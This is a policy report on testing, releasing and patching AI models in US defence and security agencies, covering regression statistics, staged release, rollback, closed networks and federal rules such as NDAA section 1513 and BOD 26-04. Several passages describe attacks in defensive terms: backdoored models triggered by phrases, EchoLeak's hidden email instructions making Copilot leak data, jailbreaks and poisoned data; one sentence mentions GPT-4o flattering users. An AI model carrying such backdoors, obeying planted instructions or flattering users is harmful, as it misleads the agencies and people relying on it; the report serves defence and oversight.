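Language models are harder to compare because they can answer the same question differently each time. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions 50 times each. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance was an unlikely explanation. They compared each pair of models on three benchmarks, and the newer model had a higher average score in six of the nine comparisons. In those six, it was still reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of questions. Xu and Wu chose benchmarks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the models, so everyday work may show fewer changes.

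When each question was asked only once, just 87 of the 202 reliable declines in the nine comparisons appeared as a right answer turning wrong, and about half of the apparent new failures were not reliable declines. A ministry that compares versions should therefore ask each important question many times.

Some regressions affect only programs that read the model's output. On a test of following instructions, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under strict marking but almost the same when Xu and Wu ignored small differences in format. A program that expects an exact layout could stop working after a change that a person might not notice. The wording of the prompt also affects how often regressions occur. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested how newer models judged whether documents were relevant to a search. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash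 to 3.5 caused regressions in 4.8% of cases with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

A ministry therefore needs tests built from its own prompts and work. Public benchmarks are a poor substitute. For example, only four of the 500 general-knowledge questions that Xu and Wu used were on military science.

### How many tests are enough?

Suppose a version fails on a fraction $p$ of requests, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. For small $p$, this falls to 5% when

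$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, if no failures occur in $n$ independent trials, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug safety specialists use this rule for side effects that nobody had in a trial.

A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 requests. If one trial fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. Running 1,000 trials without a failure shows only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and a version that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass such a test nine times out of ten.

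Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 matters in a large service, because at 200,000 requests a day it means 20 failures daily. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) points out that a model often receives orders of magnitude more queries in use than in testing. It proposes estimating a risk score for each test query and extrapolating to the number of queries expected in use. This takes far fewer queries than testing at that scale, but depends on the trend continuing.

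Marking the answers often takes the most work. If an analyst needs five minutes to judge a summary, 30,000 summaries take 2,500 hours. That would be hard to fit into the Department of War's 30-day target for new models. Programs can mark translations or summaries faster, but somebody has to check the programs.

Testing a system's parts separately can take fewer trials than testing the whole. Suppose an assistant does harm only if the model produces a bad answer and the filter misses it. Running 300 trials of each without a failure would put both failure rates below about 1%. If the two fail independently, the rates can be multiplied, which puts the rate of harm below about 1 in 10,000. But they may not be independent, since an unusual dialect might confuse both the model and the filter. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) notes that if failures can depend on each other in any way, testing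 the components of such a system separately gains nothing over testing it as a whole.

The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so it provides no protection against a backdoor.

### Shadow running, staged release, pinning and rollback

Shadow running, which Cisco uses for its retrained filters, also suits whole models. Both versions answer the same live requests and staff compare the answers, but users see only the old version's. The operator needs enough computing power to run both. Agents are harder to test this way because the shadow copy mustn't send emails or change records. Once the two versions choose different actions, the shadow copy doesn't receive the results its own action would have produced.

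A staged release gives the update to a small share of users first and widens only if no fault appears. CISA, FBI and ACSC's *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), joint American and Australian guidance, recommends starting with the supplier's own staff and then a few customers. It also calls for written limits on acceptable error rates and, where necessary, an emergency stop. Microsoft suggests that organisations updating its security software put less valuable machines in the early groups. Staged release works well for catching crashes, but an AI model can fail on only one kind of work. If a press office tries the new version first, it won't discover that the model misreads intercepted messages, so the early group should include a few people from each important line of work.

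Version pinning means staying on a named version until the operator decides to move. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends pinning where suppliers allow it, and running a full set of tests after every model update, even a minor one. But CISA, FBI and ACSC warn that staying on an older version is less safe than it seems, because it may lack critical patches. CrowdStrike's customers can now delay rule files, but those who wait go without the latest information about threats, Meyers says in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress, shares updates*. For a hosted model, pinning ends when the supplier retires the version. Suppliers also rarely disclose regressions, according to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026).

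Rollback is the last resort. OpenAI's rollback took a day, even on its own computers, because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults in the process. An operator should keep the old weights together with the prompts, adapters and serving software that worked with them, and should practise switching back to them. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution* found that rolling back after a successful upgrade can break substantially more than the upgrade did. Rollback also can't correct reports that analysts have already written using the faulty version.

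### Patch now or test longer?

NIST, the US standards agency, set out the basic trade-off in August 2025, when it revised its security controls for updates. Installing a patch quickly gives attackers less time to exploit the vulnerability but raises the risk that a poorly tested patch will disrupt operations.

A made-up example shows how much the right amount of testing depends on whether attackers are already using the vulnerability. In this example, a break-in costs an agency $10 million and a faulty patch costs $2 million. An untested patch has a 10% chance of being faulty, and each day of testing halves that chance. Each day without the patch adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a break-in if no attacks are known, and 2 points if attackers are exploiting the vulnerability.

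| Days of testing | Expected cost, no known attacks | Expected cost, attacks under way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| 1 | $110,000 | $300,000 |
| 4 | $52,500 | $812,500 |
| 7 | $71,600 | $1,401,600 |

It is best to test for four days in the first case and to install immediately in the second. A uniform three-day deadline would cut testing one day short in the first case and allow up to three days of unnecessary delay in the second.

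A staged release can improve on both extremes. Suppose the agency facing attacks installs the patch on 5% of its machines, waits six hours, and then installs it on the rest if nothing has gone wrong. If the trial always reveals a faulty patch, the expected cost falls to about $60,000, of which $50,000 comes from the six-hour delay. That assumption is reasonable for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which crashed machines almost at once, but much less so for a change in a model's behaviour. OpenAI needed two days to recognise such a change after releasing it to everybody.

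Agencies should therefore treat a patch to serving software differently from a new model. They may need to install the patch within hours, and many of its faults will show up as crashes. A new model often improves performance rather than fixing an urgent problem, so delay does less harm. If the old model has a dangerous flaw, a filter rule may give agencies some time to test the new one.

### Closed and classified networks

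Machines that didn't connect during the 78 minutes when CrowdStrike was distributing its faulty update escaped it. A closed network gets the same benefit from slow deliveries, because other customers often discover a fault before anyone carries the file in. A ministry that imported OpenAI's models a month late could have skipped the April 2025 version if somebody had followed the supplier's notices and stopped the transfer. But public users won't find faults that affect only classified work.

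The delay also leaves known vulnerabilities unpatched. Attackers can't reach them directly from the internet, but an insider can exploit them, and so can a malicious document that analysts import for translation.

Updates delivered by hand often come in batches. If a monthly disk contains new weights, serving software and drivers, and the assistant gets worse, the operator won't know which one caused it. Installing them one at a time helps, as long as the operator also tests the final combination, because changes that look good separately, as OpenAI's did, can still cause problems together.

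The larger difficulty is that telemetry, the automatic reports that software sends to its maker, may not be allowed to leave the network. In an ordinary staged release, the supplier watches these reports and stops the release if they show problems. On a closed network, the operator has to do this itself, with its own early group, error limits and emergency stop. Evidence also accumulates slowly on a small network. If 2,000 analysts each make 20 requests a day, a trial group of 5% produces 2,000 requests a day and needs 15 days to reach 30,000.

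The supplier can't see failures that happen on a classified network, so it can't investigate them. Staff may be able to recreate a fault with an unclassified example and send that to the supplier, but some faults will appear only with classified material. The operator should therefore keep a classified test set on the network and run it on every new version. The supplier can't train a model on those questions, so the results are more trustworthy than public benchmark scores.

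Recovery also has to work without outside help. Microsoft's new recovery tool for Windows machines that can't restart depends on Microsoft sending them a repair, which it can't do on a closed network. CrowdStrike's sensor detects repeated crashes on the machine itself, which suits isolated equipment better. A drone or a command post would need an older version of the software stored locally and a way to switch to it when the new one fails to start.

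## What do US defence and security rules already require?

The main federal rules in force in December 2026 require agencies to patch their software and track vulnerabilities in AI systems, but contain very little about new versions of a model. The most relevant law, passed in December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write security rules for the AI systems it buys, but sets no deadline for finishing them.

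These texts differ in legal force. Federal agencies have to carry out a president's executive orders, but outsiders can't enforce the two orders described below in court. An act of Congress can bind an agency directly and its suppliers through their contracts. Guidance from NIST or the NSA is only advice unless a law, an order or a contract requires it.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Who has to act | What it adds on updates |
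|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14306 (June 2025) | In force, but most of it exempts national security systems | NIST, the Pentagon, Homeland Security and the intelligence director | Guidance on deploying patches; a place for AI vulnerabilities in existing procedures |
| NIST SP 800-53, Release 5.2.0 (August 2025) | Published catalogue of controls | Agencies, for the controls that apply to their systems | Three new controls, none required by default |
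| Sections 1512 and 1513 of the defence act for fiscal 2026 | Law | The Pentagon now, and its suppliers once their contracts change | Protection of AI systems, including weights, against tampering |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In force | Security agencies and the Treasury | A clearinghouse for vulnerabilities and patches |
| House proposals for fiscal 2027 | Not law | Nobody yet | Faster deployment, version records and reports of AI flaws |
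| NSA and NIST guidance on AI | Advice | Nobody | Evaluation, signatures and rollback |

### Executive Order 14306

The White House's *Executive Order 14306* (2025) amended President Biden's January 2025 cybersecurity order. It gave NIST until 2 September 2025 to explain "how to securely and reliably deploy patches and updates". The order doesn't define "securely" or "reliably", and the instruction applies to software in general.

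NIST also had to revise its Secure Software Development Framework, a set of recommended practices for software makers, to include the secure and reliable delivery of software. A preliminary version was due by 1 December 2025 and the final one 120 days after that. Both instructions bind only NIST, not software companies.

The order gave the heads of the defence and homeland security departments and the Director of National Intelligence until 1 November 2025 to add "AI software vulnerabilities and compromises" to their existing procedures for managing vulnerabilities. This includes tracking and reporting incidents, and sharing technical traces that help others recognise an attack.

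A flaw in a package such as LiteLLM plainly counts as an AI software vulnerability. It is less clear whether a backdoor in a model's weights does, because the order doesn't define "AI software vulnerability". Existing procedures also tend to be designed for flaws that have a CVE identifier and will get a patch, and a flaw in a model may have neither. The order sets no time limit for fixes.

Except for one subsection on cryptography, the order's main sections don't apply to national security systems or to others that the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies identify as "debilitating impact systems". That subsection concerns TLS 1.3, a standard for encrypting network connections, which agencies must support by 2 January 2030.

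The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies must include AI vulnerabilities in their procedures, but the order doesn't require them to apply the revised procedures to their most sensitive systems. They may well do so anyway, since running separate procedures would be awkward. The order also deleted a passage in Biden's order that had named patching as an area for new requirements on national security space systems.

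### NIST's new controls and what makes them binding

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, which NIST calls controls. NIST (2025) issued Release 5.2.0 on 27 August, a few days before the order's deadline, after a public comment period of only two weeks. NIST's *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (2016), a web page that the agency still updates, lists three additions:

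- SI-02(07), root cause analysis: when an update fails or causes a problem, the organisation finds out why, draws up a plan to correct it and carries the plan out.
- SA-15(13), logging syntax: the developer records security events in a defined electronic format, so that programs can help investigators reconstruct an incident.
- SA-24, design for cyber resiliency: the designer builds the system to keep its critical functions running during an attack and to recover afterwards.

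The first control suits an accident like CrowdStrike's, which engineers could trace to a missing input, but it is harder to apply to an AI model. OpenAI could say only what it believed had caused GPT-4o to flatter its users, and a supplier that finds a backdoor in a model may never learn which training documents caused it. The third control is easier to apply to models because an operator can keep an older version or a second supplier's model ready to run.

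NIST also revised one existing control, SI-07(12), which covers checking the integrity of software before it runs. KServe, the model-serving platform that Kliukovkin examined, lacked this kind of check for downloaded weights. NIST changed only the accompanying discussion for six other controls, including those on fixing flaws and installing updates automatically. The discussion explains a control without adding a requirement.

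Publication in the catalogue doesn't make a control binding. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a mandatory NIST standard called FIPS 200, a civilian agency first rates the harm a failure of each system could do as low, moderate or high. NIST publishes a baseline, or starting set of controls, for each level. The agency adjusts the baseline to the system, and a senior official decides whether the system may operate. Release 5.2.0 left the baselines unchanged, so no federal system has to have any of the three new controls by default. An agency can add them to a system or require them in a contract.

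The older controls in the baselines are more demanding. At every impact level, the agency must test flaw-fixing updates for side effects before installing them, and must install security updates within a period that it sets. CISA can limit the agency's choice of period, as it does with Binding Operational Directive 26-04. The baseline for high-impact systems also requires the agency to run cryptographic checks on the components it lists before installing them. NIST wrote these controls for software and firmware, so an agency has to decide whether they apply to a new set of weights or a new system prompt.

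National security systems follow an instruction known as CNSSI 1253 and are not bound by FIPS 200. The Committee on National Security Systems, a body of officials from defence, intelligence and other agencies, publishes the instruction, which takes its controls from NIST's catalogue but sets its own baselines. A new NIST control therefore becomes a requirement for a classified AI system when the Committee adds it to a baseline or when the officials responsible for that system select it. Under the exemption in Executive Order 14306, these systems can still use NIST's work, but defence and intelligence officials choose what to adopt and when.

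### Sections 1512 and 1513

Congress addressed AI systems more directly in the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a cybersecurity and governance policy for all the AI and machine learning systems it uses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The policy must address risks including counterfeit parts, data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access.

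*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), available in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws, requires the Pentagon to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI systems it acquires and for "all associated components" of their development and deployment. The section lists model weights, source code, training data, details of the methods and algorithms used, and the software that evaluates a model's trustworthiness. It doesn't list system prompts, filters or tool connectors, but "all associated components" is broad enough to include them.

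The framework has to cover several of the attacks on the update path:

- risks in the supply chain, including counterfeit parts and poisoned data
- tampering by adversaries
- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems and data
- insider threats, though the section mentions only those involving the Pentagon's own workforce
- continuous monitoring and incident reporting

Protection must be proportionate to the harm that theft or tampering could do. The Pentagon has to give priority to the most capable systems, which are likely to interest the most capable attackers. The strictest requirements should protect these systems about as well as national security systems, even when the weights are on a contractor's computers. Covering contractors' computers is sensible because the SolarWinds attackers tampered with the product before it reached any government network.

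Section 1513 does not mention patches or new versions of a model. It covers the security of updates by implication, because a framework that deals properly with tampering would need to protect them. It mostly leaves out their reliability, since a new model that performs worse than the old one involves no theft or tampering.

Section 1533 of the act partly fills this gap. According to the Congressional Research Service, it sets up a team to write a framework for assessing AI models across the Pentagon, with performance standards and testing procedures. Section 1521, by contrast, could shorten the wait before an update enters service, because it requires mandatory timelines for the officials who approve cloud-hosted services.

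The same act has separate provisions for the intelligence agencies. Section 6601 directs the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Section 6603 calls for policies on testing standards and covers the use of publicly available models in classified environments. Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including those from the Chinese company DeepSeek, with waivers for purposes such as research and evaluation. The ban excludes some suppliers but doesn't make the remaining suppliers' updates any safer.

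### From the law to a supplier's contract

Section 1513 doesn't by itself require suppliers to change anything. The Pentagon first has to write the framework, then amend its procurement regulations "or take other similar action" so that suppliers must follow it, and the resulting terms then have to be included in suppliers' contracts.

The terms will apply to any company with a Pentagon contract or agreement to develop, deploy, store or host a covered system, including cloud providers and suppliers of hosted models. They will not apply to a company that publishes an open-weight model and has no agreement with the Pentagon. If a contractor installs that model for the Pentagon, the contractor must meet the terms, though it may know little about how the model was trained.

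Congress also told the Pentagon to limit the burden of its requirements. They must be "narrowly tailored" to the technology and the company's task where practicable, so a firm that only stores weights shouldn't face the same rules as the firm that trained them. The Secretary must also weigh the security benefits against any slowing of AI development and deployment. This clause could matter a great deal for updates, because thorough testing takes time and the Pentagon has its own 30-day target to meet. Officials could cite the clause to argue for either a shorter or a longer test, since it covers both delay and security.

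Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that neither the framework nor the contract rules have a deadline. The only fixed date in section 1513 was 16 June 2026, the deadline for a progress report to Congress. In April, the Congressional Research Service said that Congress might wish to oversee the implementation of the act's cyber and AI provisions.

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses contractors that handle certain kinds of regulated data, gives some idea of how long this can take. It is one of the existing frameworks that Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build on. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, traces CMMC to the defence act for fiscal 2020. The Pentagon completed the CMMC rules only in autumn 2025, and many contractors still weren't ready. By September 2026 it was already considering changes, according to *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry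 feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026).

CMMC is also an imperfect template for AI updates. It assesses whether a contractor keeps the government's data safe, but an agency that installs a model needs to know whether the model is safe. A company could protect every document the Pentagon gave it and still ship a model trained on poisoned web pages.

Meanwhile, in May 2026 the Pentagon announced deals with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to put their AI on classified networks (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). New procurement rules don't normally change existing agreements, so the Pentagon may have to negotiate the section 1513 terms into these deals later.

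### Proposals for fiscal 2027

Several proposals in Congress deal with new model versions much more explicitly. A House subcommittee included three of them in its May 2026 text for the next defence act, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

The first would create a framework for deploying AI systems quickly on the Pentagon's shared AI platforms. It would aim to deploy systems within 30 days of their becoming publicly available, much like the target in the Department of War's January memorandum. The Pentagon would have to set up security testing, including adversarial testing and supply chain checks, and keep a registry of each system's version history, performance, security status and compliance. Officials could reuse evidence from earlier approvals, which would save time if the new version resembles the old one in the relevant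 ways, though for an AI model that similarity has to be tested.

Thirty days is an objective, so the Pentagon wouldn't break the law by missing it. It would have to report its progress to Congress each year and measure how long it takes to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system. The section has no matching target for withdrawing a version found to be flawed, and it doesn't cover software built for a single weapon or mission. The registry is probably the most useful part, because an agency that learns of a backdoor in one version needs to find out quickly who is running that version.

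The subcommittee's second proposal is a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Its definition of an incident includes an AI system that "materially degrades mission performance or reliability", so a bad update could count even if no attacker was involved. A vulnerability could be a "systemic issue" as well as an exploitable weakness. This wording suits models better than that of Executive Order 14306, since a problem doesn't have to be called a software vulnerability to qualify. The programme would protect soldiers, civilian staff and contractors from reprisal for reports made in good faith.

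For certain incidents and vulnerabilities, the Pentagon would need a written plan for correcting the problem. It would also have to confirm that the plan's measures were in place before anyone continued using the system. The text doesn't require it to confirm that the measures work, which is harder. That may be realistic, because no inspector can yet certify that a flaw has been removed from a large model. But an official could truthfully confirm that a supplier had fine-tuned a model on clean examples even if the model's backdoor still worked.

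The third proposal would give the Pentagon a year to revise its policies on autonomous weapons and on AI systems that influence decisions about the use of force. The new policies would need "criteria and procedures for rapidly fielding capabilities" after material changes to software, models, data or operational context. Listing data and context separately is wise, because a target-recognition model may need new tests when its operators move it from desert to city, even if its weights have not changed.

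The 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 already requires further testing when an autonomous weapon changes after its initial operational tests, including regression tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. The directive covers far less than the proposal would, because it applies only to weapon systems and not, for example, to an assistant that summarises intelligence. The House text would extend coverage to planning and targeting tools, but it emphasises getting changed systems back into the field quickly.

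The subcommittee's text would also loosen funding rules, letting the Pentagon use operations, procurement or research funds at any stage of a piece of software's life, including upgrades and retirement. An office that has money to buy a system but none to modify it can't keep that system up to date.

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill in October 2026. Vincent reports that it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to other conditions. They would have to report national security incidents, such as stolen model weights, within 72 hours of discovery. They would have to report material vulnerabilities in a model, or worrying behaviour by it, within seven days of discovering that the issue was material, so the timing would depend heavily on how quickly a company reached that conclusion. The companies would also have to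 disclose who can access their weights, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. None of these duties would require a company to fix the flaws it reports.

None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text negotiated between the two chambers on 8 December. The bill, which negotiators named the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), includes a pilot programme in section 234 for automated tools that manage the security of data in AI systems. The pilot could help protect training and retrieval data, but it is much narrower than the House subcommittee's plans for new models.

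### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, applies directly to national security systems, unlike the 2025 order. It gave the Committee on National Security Systems 30 days to "prioritize the cyber defense" of these systems by taking appropriate and expeditious action, and gave the Secretary of War the same instruction for his department's systems. The wording is so general that either could comply without changing any rule on updates. The order was more definite about civilian systems, telling CISA to issue binding directives within the same 30 days.

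The order also required a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and patches by early July. The Treasury leads it with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director. AI companies and critical infrastructure operators take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate searches for vulnerabilities, confirm which findings are real, decide which to fix first, and coordinate patch distribution.

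The clearinghouse is mainly a response to the use of AI to find flaws. If AI models discover vulnerabilities faster than programmers can fix them, someone has to decide which to fix first. Serving software and drivers could benefit as much as any other programs. The clearinghouse is less suited to flaws in the models themselves, which rarely have a patch to distribute, and the order gives it no power to make a supplier write a patch or a customer install one.

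A separate part of the order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for powerful new models. Under it, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models qualify, based on their ability to carry out cyber operations. The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for releasing AI models.

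The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that part of the order, and they have used other powers. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions...* (October 2026) argues that this is a licensing system in practice. In November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't easily judge how it works.

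The order doesn't specify how much a model must change before it counts as new, so it is unclear whether an updated version must go through the process again. If a supplier retrained a model to remove a backdoor and then had to wait 30 days for a government review, its customers would have to use the flawed version or do without the model in the meantime. An exception for urgent repairs would avoid this, but someone would have to define what counts as a repair.

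### Guidance on updating AI systems

The fullest government advice on updating AI systems is still the April 2024 guidance from the NSA and its partners, which is not binding. Besides version control and a full evaluation of each new model, it recommends the following:

- Check the origin and integrity of every file with digital signatures and hashes.
- Keep an encrypted copy of each release in tamper-proof storage, with the hashes and keys somewhere else.
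- Require two people to act together before anyone can use privileged access to the weights.
- Inspect imported models in a separate, secure environment before moving them to the main network.
- Prepare automated rollback to the last version known to be good, with a person supervising.

An operator that followed all this advice would block most known attacks on repositories and downloads, and could recover quickly from a bad release. The advice would be less effective against a backdoor that the model had learned before the supplier signed it. It recommends adversarial testing after each modification and scanning for malicious code, but it dates from 2024 and predates the newer methods for finding triggers.

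The NSA and its partners wrote the guidance for organisations that install and run AI systems made by somebody else. They state that it doesn't apply to organisations that only use a system that another party operates. It therefore doesn't cover an agency that relies on a hosted model, even though such an agency has the least control over updates. The agency's best protection is probably its contract, where it can ask for notice of changes, access to the previous version and the supplier's test results.

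In May 2025, the NSA and its partners added guidance on AI data security, which recommends digitally signing trusted revisions of data. Signatures would help with retrieval documents, which staff often add without any check. The same year, the Pentagon's chief information officer published a guide to applying the department's existing cybersecurity risk process to AI systems.

In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of controls to AI through a set of overlays, which are ready-made selections and adjustments of controls for particular kinds of system. The proposed overlays cover generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and the work of AI developers. They could settle questions that the general catalogue leaves open, such as whether an agency should test a new adapter as it would a software patch. Like the controls themselves, an overlay becomes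 a requirement only when an agency or another authority adopts it.

In July 2024, NIST also published a version of its Secure Software Development Framework for makers of generative AI models. It adds practices for protecting weights and training data from unauthorised changes. NIST is revising the general framework because of Executive Order 14306 and published a draft in December 2025.

### What suppliers have to attest

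In 2022 the White House Office of Management and Budget told civilian agencies to use software only from producers who attested that they followed NIST's secure development practices. The policy, which lasted a few years, applied to older software once it had a major new version, and to online services whose suppliers changed the code continuously. Had it remained in force, suppliers of hosted AI models might have had to sign the same form as suppliers of other online services.

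An attestation is a company's own statement, so it is weaker evidence than an inspection. SolarWinds could have signed one in good faith while intruders were altering its builds. But a false statement to the government can have legal consequences, which gives executives a reason to find out whether their engineers follow the practices. Biden's January 2025 order would have required suppliers to submit evidence that officials could check, but Executive Order 14306 deleted that plan.

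In January 2026, the budget office also withdrew the 2022 policy, which it considered burdensome and too focused on compliance. Its replacement, memorandum M-26-05, requires each agency to set its own software and hardware security policy, based on the risks it faces. Agencies must keep an inventory of their software and hardware. They may still ask for the old attestation form, or write contracts that entitle them to a list of a product's components.

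This flexibility could suit AI systems, because an agency can now ask for evidence that fits the model it is buying, including details of fine-tuning data and regression tests, which the old form did not cover. But two agencies could also buy the same model on different terms, with only one entitled to advance notice of the next update.

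## How fast must known flaws be fixed, and do the deadlines fit AI systems?

In June 2026, CISA gave US civilian agencies new deadlines for fixing known vulnerabilities, from three days for the most dangerous to the next major upgrade for the least dangerous. The deadlines, set in Binding Operational Directive 26-04, suit the software around an AI model fairly well. But they depend on CVE identifiers, which flaws in a model's learned behaviour seldom have.

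Federal law requires civilian agencies to follow binding operational directives. CISA (2026) says this one harmonises and improves two earlier directives. The 2019 directive covered systems reachable from the internet, and allowed 15 days to fix a critical vulnerability and 30 to fix a high-severity one. The 2021 directive created the KEV catalogue and normally allowed two weeks to fix a new entry. Agencies had to report their progress on the catalogue but faced no penalty for missing a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

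FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies cloud services, says agencies had until 7 August to revise their procedures and must follow the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. The deadlines count calendar days, so a three-day deadline that starts on a Friday ends on Monday, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026).

### Four questions and a deadline

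CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) bases each deadline on four yes-or-no questions:

- Listed: is the vulnerability in the KEV catalogue?
- Exposed: can untrusted people reach the system over a public network?
- Automatable: can an attacker reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them?
- Total control: does the attack give full control of the software, or reveal everything on the system?

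CISA publishes answers to three of these for each CVE, and the agency works out whether its own system is exposed. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* sets out all 16 combinations, which reduce to four lines:

| Number of yes answers | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four | 3 days |
| Two | 14 days, or 60 days if the two are "automatable" and "total control" |
| One | 14 days if listed; 60 days if exposed or automatable; next upgrade if total control |
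| None | Next upgrade |

"Next upgrade" means the next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild of the system, which could be years away.

If CISA has listed a vulnerability that gives an attacker total control, and either the system is exposed or the attack can be automated, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in. A patch does not remove an intruder who got in earlier.

Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable that CISA's accompanying guidance suggests for these cases. Within two hours of a listing, an agency checks whether it is affected. Within a day, it saves evidence that would be lost when a machine powers off, then installs the patch. It spends the second day looking for signs of an intruder and reports its findings by the end of the third.

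### An AI server and a backdoored model

Suppose a model-serving program has a vulnerability that lets anyone who can send it a request take over the machine, and that an attacker can automate the whole attack. The deadline for fixing it depends on where the server is and whether CISA has listed the vulnerability.

| Case | Listed | Exposed | Automatable | Total control | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
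| Public AI server | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days |
| Public AI server, after listing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days and a check for compromise |
| Internal AI server | No | No | Yes | Yes | 60 days |
| Internal AI server, after listing | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | 3 days and a check for compromise |
| Backdoored model with no CVE | Not possible | Depends on the system | No official answer | No official answer | None |

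The internal server's deadline can drop from 60 days to three overnight, so an agency that plans to use all 60 days should test the patch early and keep it ready. The agency can extend the public server's deadline from three days to 60 by taking the server off the internet before the listing. Taking it offline after the listing doesn't help, because the other three answers are still yes.

The directive is vague about what a check for compromise involves. IANS Research expects agencies mostly to search their logs for known signs of an attack. On an AI server, they should also compare the model's files with the supplier's signed hashes, because an intruder could have altered the weights before leaving. They would need to check adapters, system prompts and filters the same way, and replace any passwords or keys stored on the machine.

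The table doesn't work for the backdoored model. Suppose an agency learns that its summarising assistant drops certain facts when a trigger phrase appears in a document. CISA defines KEV status by CVE identifier, so a backdoor without one can't enter the catalogue, and CISA publishes no answers to the table's questions about automation and control for it. The agency could answer those questions itself. If the assistant is internal and the backdoor gives only limited control over its output, the agency might decide the repair can wait for the next upgrade. But the next version could contain the same backdoor.

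### Which AI flaws have a CVE

Developers and researchers already use CVEs for much of the software in AI systems. In 2025, vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, received a CVE for a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. The flaw let an attacker who could reach certain network connections send malicious pickle data and run programs on the server. The same year, mcp-remote, which connects AI assistants to remote tools, received a CVE for a flaw that let a malicious tool server run commands on the user's computer. In May 2025, CISA added to the KEV catalogue a flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI agents, that let attackers run code without logging in.

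The CVE system has never entirely excluded flaws in a model's learned behaviour. A 2019 CVE described how attackers could copy the learned model in Proofpoint's email filter by collecting its scores, and then use the copy to write emails that got past the filter. In 2025, Microsoft assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, a flaw in its Copilot assistant that let instructions hidden in an email make the assistant leak a company's data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

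A CVE would work well for a poisoned open-weight model because agencies could search their systems for the affected file's known hash. However, the search would miss fine-tuned or compressed copies.

Jailbreaks fit the CVE system much less well. Thousands of different prompts may exploit the same weakness, and it isn't clear whether they should share one identifier. A CVE record normally lists the versions that have the flaw, and the supplier later announces a version that fixes it. With a jailbreak, the supplier may only be able to say that the next model resists the attack more often. If every such weakness had an identifier, the list could grow very long without helping agencies decide what to install.

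Suppliers may also deny that a flaw exists. Ray, an open-source program that spreads AI work over many computers, let anyone who could reach it run jobs without logging in. Its developer, Anyscale, disputed the CVE, saying that users should run Ray only on trusted networks. Attackers took over exposed Ray servers anyway. Suppliers can dispute a tendency in a model's answers far more easily than a missing login.

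Most model flaws would not get into CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue even if they had a CVE identifier. CISA also requires evidence of exploitation and a clear action that fixes or contains the problem. A backdoor that makes a model leave a sentence out of a summary produces little evidence of exploitation, and the only clear action may be to stop using the model.

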